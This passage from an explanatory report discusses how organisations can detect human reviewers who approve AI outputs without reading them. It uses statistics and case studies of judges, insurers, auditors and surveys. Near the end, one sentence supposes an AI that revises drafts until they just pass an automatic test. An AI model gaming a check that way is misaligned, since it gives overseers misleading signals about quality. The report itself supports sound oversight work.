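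Court officials offered the Tribune two innocent explanations for quick approvals of long affidavits. A judge may have read the application before and denied it, or several applications from one investigation may contain the same facts. Excluding resubmitted applications addresses the first. The second remains plausible for some warrants, because about half of the warrants approved within a minute had affidavits that closely matched another.

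### A minimum reading time

The Utah method can be turned into a simple test for AI outputs. If an output contains *W* words that the reviewer has to read, and nobody can read such text properly at more than *v* words a minute, the minimum reading time is

T = W / v

A reviewer who approves an output in less than the minimum reading time cannot have read all of it in that sitting. This minimum applies only to approvals, because a reviewer who finds a serious fault in the first paragraph can reject the output without reading further.

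Take a 600-word output, such as a letter to a patient. At 650 words a minute, the minimum is 55 seconds. Four reviewers who approve it might leave these times:

| Recorded time | Speed needed to read all 600 words | What the time establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,800 words a minute | The reviewer read at most about 217 words, or 36% |
| 70 seconds | 514 words a minute | A very fast reader could have reached the end |
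| 3 minutes | 200 words a minute | There was time to read the letter at an ordinary pace |
| 10 minutes | 60 words a minute | There was time to read it several times |

The 20-second approval is good evidence that the reviewer did not read the letter. The other times don't show that the reviewer read the letter, because it may have been open while they did something else.

The assumed reading speed determines which reviewers the test flags. At 238 words a minute, the minimum time for this letter would be 2 minutes 31 seconds, and the test would flag many reviewers who read quickly. A faster speed, such as 650 words a minute, produces fewer false positives but misses anyone who waits a minute before clicking.

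A careful reviewer can fall below even a generous limit if *W* is too high. If 200 of the 600 words are a standard template that the reviewer knows by heart, the minimum falls from 55 seconds to 37. The logged time must also include every occasion on which the reviewer opened the item, and it will still omit any reading they did in an email or on paper. A single approval below the minimum may be a misclick, so it is safer to look for a large share of such approvals and to ask the reviewer about them before drawing conclusions.

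### Does review time rise with length and difficulty?

People who read what they approve take longer to review longer texts. In Utah, the correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time was 0.069, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.066 when only the facts were counted. De Figueiredo and colleagues call this effectively zero.

But they also ran a regression that controlled for the type of crime, the district, the date and the judge's background, and found that each extra 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review. This is compatible with the low correlation because review times vary widely for reasons unrelated to reading. The longest approval left in the data took 43 hours. Suppose every judge takes exactly one more minute for every 600 words, and the lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 words. Differences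 in length would then add a standard deviation of about 1.7 minutes to review times. If interruptions add a standard deviation of 24 minutes, the correlation between length and review time is only 0.07, even though every judge spends longer on longer texts. The low correlation is therefore poor evidence that judges weren't reading.

In the regression, judges got through the extra text at an average of 600 words a minute, which is skimming speed. They may all have skimmed it, or about 40% of them may have read it at 238 words a minute while the rest skipped it, which would produce the same average.

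In an approval queue, comparing review time with output length works best within one reviewer's log. A reviewer who reads at 400 words a minute should spend about 2 minutes 15 seconds longer on a 1,200-word output than on a 300-word one, while a reviewer who clicks without reading will spend about the same time on both. Comparing medians, or ranking the times from shortest to longest, keeps a few interruptions from distorting the result.

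The test needs a reasonable number of items. Suppose item lengths have a standard deviation of 300 words, and factors other than length give review times a standard deviation of two minutes. With about 60 items, the test would detect this reader's pattern four times out of five. Failing to detect it in 15 items would be very weak evidence that it is absent.

Among outputs of equal length, review time should also rise with difficulty. A reply that quotes six numbers from an account should take longer to check than one that explains opening hours. A reviewer who spends the same time on both probably isn't checking the numbers.

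Neither test is conclusive. A careful reviewer of refunds may look only at the amount and the recipient, which takes the same time however long the explanation is.

Comparing reviewers with each other is even riskier. In one Utah district, some judges took nine or ten times as long as their fastest colleague. But in a regression that controlled for other differences, former criminal defence lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster on average than other judges. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that these judges may have learned where the problems usually are by challenging warrants, but caution that the data cannot establish the cause. A rule that flagged the fastest judges might therefore catch some of the most expert ones.

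### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

A more extreme case is PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the health insurer Cigna, which ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on in 2023. The system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If they don't match, it proposes refusing payment, and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. Signing is equivalent to approving an AI output, although the result for the patient is a denial.

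Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At 650 words a minute, a person could read 13 words in that time.

A doctor who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim may have spent much longer on some claims than on others. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about ten seconds, or about 0.2 seconds per claim. An average of 1.2 seconds is equivalent to one batch of 50 every minute. A doctor could have that average by keeping one file open for 50 seconds and then signing the whole batch in ten, or by looking at the list for a minute. Either way, if a proper review takes at least a minute, the doctor could have properly reviewed at most one claim in 50.

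There is evidence besides the timing that doctors didn't review these claims individually. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It later listed four objections, which ProPublica published with its replies. According to Cigna, the article confused refusing payment with refusing care, wrongly said that doctors had incentives to deny care, implied that Cigna had kept savings that went to its clients, and suggested that PXDX handled all claims. Cigna did not dispute the number of denials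 or the time spent on them in any of these objections.

These figures show that the doctors could not have read the files, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. Appeals would reveal only some of the mistakes, since Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal. A congressional committee noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. Those were denials of requests for approval before treatment, not of PXDX claims, so the rate may not apply to PXDX denials.

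Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 allege that its doctors used PXDX to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In its court answer, Cigna (2025) admits using PXDX to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but denies that PXDX is an "algorithm" or that the company's decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law.

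A judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that some claims were filed too late and that three of the patients could not sue over PXDX. Two patients remained after another withdrew in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

As of late August 2026, the two sides had nearly finished exchanging documents, and Cigna had handed over almost 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the patients file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

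### Checking whether there was enough time

An organisation can test for impossible workloads even if its log has no opening times. The number of items that a reviewer properly reviews, multiplied by the minutes each one needs, cannot exceed the minutes available:

items × minutes needed per item ≤ minutes available

One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Forty eight-hour working days contain 19,200 minutes, which leaves 9.5 seconds per claim if the doctor did nothing else. At one minute each, the claims would have taken more than 2,000 hours, but those two months contain only 1,416 hours, including nights and weekends. Within normal working hours, the doctor could have spent one minute on at most 16% of the claims.

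The same calculation works for the 600-word AI letters. At the minimum of 55 seconds each, nobody can read more than about 520 in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who approves 900 in that time must have left at least 42% of them partly or wholly unread. This is a conservative estimate because it allows no time for breaks, looking anything up or correcting mistakes.

The capacity check is harder to dispute than a flag based on individual timestamps, because it doesn't depend on when the timer started for each review. If a manager has set a quota of 900 letters, the check also shows that the workload is the problem. Passing it is only weak evidence that a reviewer read the letters carefully.

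### What happens when reviewers get less time

The US patent office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application, and cuts it when the examiner is promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. As their time allowance fell, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality.

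Following the same examiners over time rules out permanent differences in their skill or strictness. Promotion also brings experience and often more independence, so the shorter allowance may not explain the whole change. But experience alone should have improved the examiners' decisions, and the additional patents were worse than average.

Patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application, so a minimum reading time would never flag them. Reading the application is only a small part of their job, which also includes searching for earlier inventions. Reviewers of AI outputs may likewise have enough time to read a report but too little to check its sources. If approvals rise just after a manager increases the quota, the shorter time per item is a more likely cause than a sudden loss of diligence.

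## How often flagged reviewers turned out to be careless

A flag that separates careful reviewers from careless ones fairly well can still be wrong about most of the people it marks, because careful reviewers usually far outnumber rubber-stampers. Suppose 50 of an organisation's 1,000 reviewers are rubber-stampers, and a flag marks 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would mark 40 rubber-stampers and about 48 careful reviewers, so only about 46% of the flags would be right.

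In general, if a share π of reviewers are rubber-stampers, and the flag marks a share *s* of them and a share *q* of the careful reviewers, the share of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

With the same flag and 1,000 reviewers, the result depends heavily on π:

| Rubber-stampers among 1,000 reviewers | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
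| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

An organisation rarely knows which row applies to it. If rubber-stampers are uncommon, it gains more from reducing false positives than from finding every rubber-stamper. In the second row, flagging all 50 rubber-stampers would still leave only 51% of flags correct. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 81%.

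Requiring two warning signs, such as a high approval rate and a high volume of work, can reduce false positives. If each sign marks 80% of rubber-stampers and 5% of careful reviewers, and the two are unrelated within each group, both together mark 32 rubber-stampers and about two careful reviewers. But the signs are often related, since an expert with easy items will approve a lot and work fast. If half of the careful reviewers who show one sign also show the other, there are about 24 false positives, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 93% to 57%.

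### Congress and the "red-flag" judges

Two audits of US disability judges, in 2014 and 2025, reached nearly opposite conclusions about judges with extreme approval rates. After the Social Security Administration (SSA) has refused a claim for disability benefits, usually twice, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge "allows" the claim by granting benefits. A judge who allows claims without examining them lets unsound ones through, much like a reviewer who approves AI outputs unread. But each allowance reverses an earlier refusal, so a count of overrides would make these judges look exceptionally independent.

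The 2014 audit took place amid criticism from Congress. That June, the House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Report Finds Disability Programs’ Rubber-Stamping Judges Waste Billions* (2014) announced a staff report on judges with "red-flag" allowance rates above 75%. These judges had granted benefits to 1.3 million people between 2005 and 2013, at a lifetime cost of about $400 billion.

That sum is a poor measure of waste. The average judge allowed 65.8% of claims. If the red-flag judges heard similar claims, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of those people would still have received benefits had the judges allowed claims at the average rate.

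The committee had stronger evidence about three judges with allowance rates above 90%. An internal review of one, Charles Bridges, found that the evidence could not support 60% of a sample of his decisions. David Daugherty allowed nearly 99% of claims, and in a random sample of 128 of his decisions, only one had a hearing longer than five minutes. These cases were extreme, so they are weak evidence about a judge who allowed 76% of claims.

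Daugherty's case may have been fraud rather than carelessness. According to Senator Tom Coburn's testimony in the House Oversight Committee's *Social Security Administration Oversight* (2014), Daugherty colluded with a lawyer, reassigned that lawyer's cases to himself and told the lawyer's office what medical evidence he needed. Coburn said 97 of the lawyer's clients had identical assessments of what work they could still do. The approval rate was a reason to look at Daugherty, but the reassigned cases and identical assessments were much more specific evidence of fraud.

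### The 2014 audit

In January 2014, before the staff report came out, two congressional chairmen asked the agency's inspector general to examine a narrower group of judges. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identified 44 judges, about 4% of the total, who had closed at least 700 cases and allowed at least 85% of claims in two separate fiscal years between 2007 and 2013. Auditors randomly selected 275 of these judges' roughly 180,000 allowances.

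On first reading, the auditors found 31 decisions well supported and 216 faulty. The other 28 files lacked key information. The auditors sent the 216 to SSA's Division of Quality, which would have let 88 stand, reversed five and sent 108 back to the judge for a new decision. The record did not fully support the 113 allowances that would have been reversed or sent back. The remaining 15 needed changes that did not affect whether the claimant got benefits.

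Many cases that go back to a judge end in another allowance. The auditors assumed, based on earlier outcomes, that 27% of the 108 cases, or 29, would end in refusal or dismissal. They added the five reversals and an estimated four of the incomplete files, for a total of 38.

| Standard | Allowances that failed | Share of the 275 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors' first reading | 216 | 79% |
| The quality division would reverse the decision or send it back | 113 | 41% |
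| Estimated to end in refusal or dismissal | 38 | 14% |

The last figure best indicates how many people received benefits they should not have. The middle figure may better indicate how thoroughly the judges worked, because a judge can reach the right answer without examining the claim.

These percentages don't show that the flag worked, because the auditors re-read only flagged judges' cases. They faulted 79% of those cases, but they may have been strict enough to fault nearly the same share of other judges' cases. The quality division wasn't a neutral second reader, because it saw only cases the auditors had already faulted.

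A separate review in fiscal year 2011 allows a partial comparison. The quality division checked a random sample of allowances from all judges before SSA paid the benefits. It sent back 17% of the full sample, compared with 32% of the decisions by the 44 flagged judges. About 4% of all judges' sampled allowances ended in refusal or dismissal after being sent back, compared with about 9% for the 44. This roughly twofold difference is the best evidence in either audit that the flag identified a real difference between judges, although it covers only one year.

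Coburn's testimony gives a less useful baseline. His staff reviewed 300 randomly selected cases from three offices. He said that 25% should never have been approved, and that SSA's own review found that judges broke its rules in 22% of similar cases. Both figures are close to the 21% of allowances that needed some action in the 2011 review, and far above the 4% that ended in refusal or dismissal. The figures probably reflect how often judges broke the rules more than how often they gave benefits to the wrong people.

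### How many of the 44 judges were careless?

A rough calculation suggests that many of the flagged judges' extra allowances were defensible. Out of 100 similar claims, a flagged judge would allow at least 85 and the average judge about 66. At the failure rates from the 2011 review, about eight of the flagged judge's allowances and three of the average judge's would be wrong. The flagged judge would therefore make about five more mistakes in 19 more allowances. The flagged judges may have heard stronger claims, or other judges may have refused people who qualified. In some cases, the evidence may have supported either decision.

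The group averages don't show how many of the 44 were careless. If 4% of a careful judge's allowances fail and 14% of a careless judge's do, a group average of 9% means half the judges were careless. If the careless judge's rate is 24% instead, the same average means only a quarter were. The audit sampled just six allowances per judge on average, which is too few to determine how many were careless. A judge with a 14% failure rate has a 40% chance of showing no failures in six cases.

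SSA had taken action against 15 of the 44 flagged judges, including training, counselling, suspension and termination. Some of the actions concerned conduct, and SSA had formally reviewed the work of only 14 of the judges, so the count doesn't show that a third of the flags were right.

### Why the 2025 audit reached a different conclusion

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) looked at the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates in fiscal year 2023 (88% to 95%) and the 12 with the lowest (6% to 21%). The average was 57%. The auditors concluded that these judges' decisions were generally accurate and that an extreme rate does not by itself indicate error.

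This time the auditors did not re-read any cases. They relied on the Appeals Council, the SSA body that hears appeals against judges' decisions. For most of the 24 judges, the council had agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. But it had reviewed between two and 159 decisions per judge, and agreement on two decisions is almost no evidence. Claimants who win also have little reason to appeal, so the council probably saw few of the allowances that would matter most in assessing a lenient judge.

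An agreement rate above 70% isn't a demanding standard. In the 2011 review, 79% of allowances by all judges passed unchanged, compared with 65% of those by the 44 flagged judges. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a judge slightly above 70% could be closer to the flagged group than to the average. SSA had also reviewed 12 of the 24 judges, examining 35 to 61 decisions by each, and found problems such as conclusions without substantial evidence. The 2025 audit does not give the error rates from those reviews.

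The different standard of review is therefore enough to explain the different conclusions, even if the two groups of judges were equally careful. Two other explanations are plausible, but neither audit tested them.

The first explanation is that the 2014 flag combined a high allowance rate with a high caseload. A judge who closes 700 cases in 2,000 working hours has less than three hours for each, so the combination is stronger evidence of haste than the rate alone. No judge would have met that caseload requirement in 2023, when the busiest closed 609 cases. Testing this explanation would require comparing busy and less busy judges with similar allowance rates.

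The 2014 flag also required high figures in two years, which makes it less sensitive to a temporary change in caseload. Extreme rates tend to persist. FedWeek's *Audit Finds Wide Range of Performance By ALJs* (2017) reports that, of 24 judges whom an earlier audit had identified as having extreme rates, six still had them in 2016, seven did not, and the other 11 had left, moved to other work or gone on leave. If extreme rates were just luck, fewer than one of the 13 remaining judges would, on average, have had an extreme rate again.

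The second explanation is that SSA had fewer careless judges by 2023. It had increased monitoring and assigned fewer cases to each judge. The number of judges who met the 2014 criteria fell from 32 in fiscal year 2009 to seven in 2013, and the number with allowance rates above 70% fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2023. If the remaining outliers were mostly lenient or had unusual caseloads, a smaller share of the judges flagged in 2023 would have been careless.

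### Honest surveys that looked faked

Survey researchers have had a similar dispute over flags for faked interviews. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins looked for copies of genuine interviews with a few answers changed to hide the copying. They flagged a survey if more than 5% of respondents matched someone else in it on over 85% of the questions. They applied this test to more than 1,000 public datasets and flagged nearly one in five.

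The 85% threshold came partly from simulations. Each simulated survey had 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, apparently with both answers equally likely. The closest match averaged 66% and never exceeded 85%.

In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) replied for the Pew Research Center that real opinions are rarely split so evenly. They repeated the simulation, letting the share answering "yes" to each question vary from 0% to 100%, which raises the average chance that two unrelated people agree on a question from one-half to two-thirds. In the typical simulated survey with 60 questions, 15% of respondents then had a close match, although none of the data were fake.

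The same problem appeared in real data. In four US telephone surveys with live monitoring of interviewers, between 12% and 39% of respondents had a close match. In a large survey on religion, the figure was 39% among Mormons and 1% among Jews. A flag based on close matches would therefore mark honest interviewers in communities where people think alike.

*Can you trust international surveys* (2016) points out that Pew had an interest in the outcome, because its own international surveys were among those under suspicion. But the article also criticises the original method for its flexible definition of a duplicate and its simplified baseline. Pew's simulations and monitored surveys are good evidence that a single threshold doesn't work for every survey.

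In Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), Robbins responded that a flag was a sign of possible fraud, not proof, and accepted that Pew had identified one innocent case. He also reported that the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, had used the tool to find a small number of fabricated interviews. The tool can therefore find real fraud, but neither side checked a random sample of flagged surveys to see how many were fake.

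A manager could easily make the same mistake with reviewers by flagging people whose own comments closely resemble each other, using a threshold based on varied work. Someone who reviews hundreds of nearly identical refunds would then look suspicious for describing the same fault in the same words. The threshold should come from careful reviewers who do similar work.

### Applications that change before the decision

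A flag based on approval rate would have marked the entire Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the US government may carry out surveillance for foreign intelligence. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, modifying eight of them.

The same report includes the court system's count of 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The government normally submits these at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court granted 157 as proposed (61%), modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. This count includes changes the government made after questions from the court, and applications it withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them.

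Walton (2013), then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, described its review process in letters to Congress. A staff lawyer reviews the draft application, often phones the government with questions and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge then indicates whether the application is likely to succeed, and the government can add information, narrow its request or drop it. Over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of the court's involvement. Yet the Department of Justice's *2013 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Report* recorded no denials among that year's 1,588 applications for electronic surveillance.

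The 24.4% figure shows that the court did more than sign applications, but it doesn't measure how well the court reviewed them. Walton acknowledged that deciding which changes counted as substantial could be a judgement call. Legal scholar Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the figure was of little use unless we knew what kind of resistance the court had offered, and he doubted that the resistance was very forceful.

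The DOJ Office of the Inspector General later examined 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The Justice Department then reported 209 errors in them to the court, four of which it considered material. The inspector general also found over 200 more places where the FBI's files did not adequately support what the application said. A judge who saw only the application could not have noticed most of these problems, so even an attentive reviewer may miss errors if the evidence isn't in what they are given.

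An organisation that lets an AI revise its work after a reviewer's comments should therefore record the decision on the first version separately. First and final approval rates can differ substantially even without informal discussions. The Utah judges approved 93% of warrants on first submission but 98% eventually. Withdrawn items should also stay in the log, because otherwise a reviewer's most useful objections may go unrecorded.

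### Making comparisons fairer

The first correction is for case mix, the differences in the work reviewers receive. An analyst uses details such as an item's type, value and difficulty to estimate the chance that a typical reviewer would reject it. Adding up these chances across a reviewer's items gives the expected number of rejections for that workload.

Suppose one reviewer handles 300 routine refunds and another handles 300 disputed ones. Colleagues would reject 1% of the routine refunds and 10% of the disputed ones, so the expected number of rejections is three for the first reviewer and 30 for the second. If the first rejects three and the second rejects 12, the second has the higher rejection rate despite making only 40% of the expected rejections. Comparing unadjusted rates would therefore wrongly flag the first reviewer.

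Large differences between disability judges remain after this correction. In *Social Security Disability* (2017), GAO, the audit agency for Congress, used a statistical model to account for characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices. For a typical claim, the estimated allowance rate still differed by as much as 46 percentage points between judges near the top and bottom of the range.

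Case mix matters, but it is unlikely to explain all the differences in allowance rates. Claimants with a representative won benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Yet within one office, one judge allowed 91% of claims and another allowed 21%. SSA's policy is to assign cases in rotation, so local conditions can hardly explain that gap, although some of the 27 staff the 2025 auditors interviewed attributed differences in allowance rates to local health care or industry.

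Adjustment bases the expected number of rejections on what other reviewers usually do. If most of them have stopped checking, that number will be low and a rubber-stamper will look normal.

The second correction allows for the number of items each person has reviewed. A funnel plot shows each reviewer as a point, with their number of items along the bottom and their rate up the side. Around the expected rate *p*, the limits for *n* items are roughly

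p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for limits that should contain 95% of reviewers and 3.09 for 99.8%. The limits are wide for small caseloads and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape. With an expected rejection rate of 3.4%, they are:

| Items reviewed | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% to 7.0% | 0% to 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% to 4.5% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
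| 10,000 | 3.0% to 3.8% | 2.8% to 4.0% |

A reviewer who rejects nothing is within the limits after 100 items but well outside them after 1,000. The formula is only approximate when it predicts few rejections, so an exact calculation is better for small caseloads.

The plot's limits can be too narrow for large caseloads because they allow for luck but not for ordinary differences in strictness. At an average allowance rate of 57%, the 99.8% limits for a disability judge with 250 decisions are 47% and 67%. The 2025 auditors note that most judges' rates fall between 40% and 70%, so the plot would flag many unremarkable judges. If careful judges' underlying rates have a standard deviation of eight points, allowing for that variation widens the limits to about 30% and 84%. All 24 judges in the 2025 audit would still fall outside them, so luck and ordinary variation don't explain their rates well.

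The third correction is for the number of reviewers under comparison. With 95% limits, about 50 of 1,000 careful reviewers would fall outside by chance, compared with about two with 99.8% limits. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than dividing the permitted error by the number of tests, and controls the expected share of flags that are due to chance. It works as follows for a 10% limit:

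1. For each reviewer, calculate the probability that a careful person would have a record at least as extreme.
2. Rank the reviewers from the lowest probability to the highest.
3. Compare the probability at rank *k* with 10% × k/1,000. At rank 40, for example, the threshold is 0.4%.
4. Find the last reviewer in the ranking whose probability is below the threshold, and flag everyone up to that point.

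The 10% limit covers only flags caused by chance. A careful reviewer can still be a genuine outlier, and stay flagged after all three corrections, because they are lenient or because their items were unusually easy in a way the adjustment missed.

### What to do after a flag

A flag justifies a back-check, in which someone else reviews a sample of the reviewer's items, mixed with items from unflagged reviewers matched by type and date. The back-checkers should not know who made each decision, what it was or whether a flag prompted the check. They should see rejected items as well as approved ones, since approved items can't show whether the reviewer rejected good ones. Giving some items to two back-checkers would show how often careful people disagree.

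It makes sense to test the flag before judging individuals. For the 1,000 reviewers from the start of this section, suppose the AI is wrong 3% of the time. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of faults, about 0.6% of the outputs they approve are faulty, compared with 3% for a rubber-stamper. The flagged group contains both kinds of reviewer, so about 1.7% of its approvals should be faulty, against about 0.6% in the unflagged group. Back-checking about 1,600 approvals from each group would detect that difference four times out of five, and would require fewer than 20 approvals from each flagged reviewer.

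Judging one reviewer takes far more back-checks. A rule that marks a reviewer as careless when back-checkers find at least six faults in 300 of their approvals would identify about 88% of rubber-stampers and wrongly mark about 1% of careful reviewers. Five planted errors would separate the two groups at least as well, if they were as hard to spot as the AI's own errors. An organisation could therefore plant errors first and do the 300-approval back-check only for reviewers who miss them.

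Checking a sample of unflagged reviewers will catch few rubber-stampers. In this example, ten remain among about 912 unflagged reviewers, so checking 100 would find about one. The sample's main purpose is to show how many faults the back-checkers find in ordinary work. If they find as many there as in the flagged reviewers' work, the organisation should stop using the flag.

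## What rotation and independent re-checks reveal about auditors

An organisation can also back-check everyone's work at random. The best evidence on what this reveals comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure pollution at factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent ones. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors caught at most 12% of the plants over the limit.

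### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. A plant that could pollute heavily must hire an audit firm, which visits three times a year, takes measurements and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who passes a plant that exceeds the pollution limit is like a reviewer who approves a faulty output.

The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so lenient auditors win business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

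The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them (233) for a new scheme in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
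- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

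Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old scheme. Auditors did not know they might be checked, and the results affected neither their pay nor the regulator's decisions. These checks therefore measured the auditors' normal behavior, and the 7% and 59% figures come from them.

The particulate comparison covers only 74 plants, and the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the new scheme, so the 59% figure may not be exact for the whole group. Emissions also vary from day to day, which makes a single mismatch weak evidence against an auditor. But random variation would push some readings up and others down, so it can't explain a gap of 52 percentage points in one direction.

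### Readings just below the limit

The auditors' own figures already looked suspicious. Under the old scheme, 73% of their particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Such clustering next to a threshold, which statisticians call bunching, is what you would expect from someone who wants a plant to pass without attracting attention.

The back-checks rule out two innocent explanations for the bunching. Plants might have cut their emissions to just below the limit and stopped there because cleaning up costs money, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case the true emissions would bunch too, but only 19% of the back-check readings were in the same range.

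The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had made clean plants look dirtier than they were. Plants are unlikely to have paid for that, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors reported a narrow pass by default because it was cheaper than taking and documenting a proper sample.

Bunching could identify individual dishonest auditors from as few as ten readings each. Suppose each reading has a 19% chance of falling in the suspicious range if the auditor is honest, and a 73% chance if the auditor is dishonest. Flagging anyone with at least six such readings out of ten would catch about 90% of the dishonest auditors and wrongly flag about 0.5% of the honest ones. These estimates assume that the readings are independent, which they won't be if an auditor's plants all use the same equipment. They also rely on the 19% baseline, which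 nobody knew until the back-checks.

The same test would work for reviewers who score AI outputs, for example out of 100 with 80 needed for release. A reviewer whose scores cluster between 80 and 84 may be choosing a safe number without reading the outputs. But honest scores may also cluster there if the AI revises each draft until it just passes an automatic test. Having someone else score the same drafts without seeing the first scores would show which explanation is right.

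### What the experiment can and cannot credit

Across all pollutants, the new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors under the old scheme reported about 35% as many violations as the back-checks found, compared with about 86% under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new scheme, with 39% of particulate readings still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

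Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the improvement can be attributed to the package of changes as a whole. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because no group of plants received only some of them.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both schemes at once. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new scheme than under the old one, so the new scheme did not work merely by attracting better auditors. This matters when judging a reviewer from a decision record, because firms that looked careless under one set of incentives did much better work under another in the same year.

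The evidence for the effect of each part of the new scheme is weaker. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms with a recent back-check became more accurate at plants under the old scheme, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would have had a weak effect, since auditors would still have needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

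Plants also cut their pollution under the new scheme, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions concentrated at the dirtiest plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to a funder, describes a parallel trial that raised government inspections from about two a year to four. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

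The Gujarat auditors had a financial reason to pass bad plants, which most reviewers of AI outputs lack. The gap between the auditors' reports and the truth is therefore probably larger than most organisations would find among their own reviewers. Reviewers most resemble these auditors when the team that built the AI selects them and rewards them for getting through reviews quickly.

### Using rotation to compare reviewers

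When the experiment began, Gujarat already had a rotation rule that barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The rule did little good, presumably because the plant chose its next auditor and could pick another lenient one.

Rotation reveals more when someone independent chooses the successor and compares the two records. If the successor finds many faults in a queue where the predecessor found almost none, the predecessor probably missed similar ones. Suppose two reviewers each handle 500 items a month and swap queues after the first month. The table gives the number of real faults each one catches:

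| | Refund queue | Complaints queue |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Reviewer A: 1 | Reviewer B: 12 |
| Month 2 | Reviewer B: 11 | Reviewer A: 2 |

After the first month, reviewer A could say that the AI handles refunds well. The second month makes that unlikely, because B finds 11 faults among the refunds and A finds few among the complaints. If both reviewers were equally good, a gap as large as either of these would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

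The swap also gives an estimate of how much better B is. Each count is roughly the number of items times the AI error rate times the reviewer's catch rate. Multiplying B's two counts, dividing by the product of A's two counts and taking the square root gives

√((12 × 11) / (1 × 2)) ≈ 8

so B's catch rate is about eight times A's. A permanent difference between the queues cancels out, and so does an AI update that changes both error rates by the same proportion. With counts this small, the estimate is very rough.

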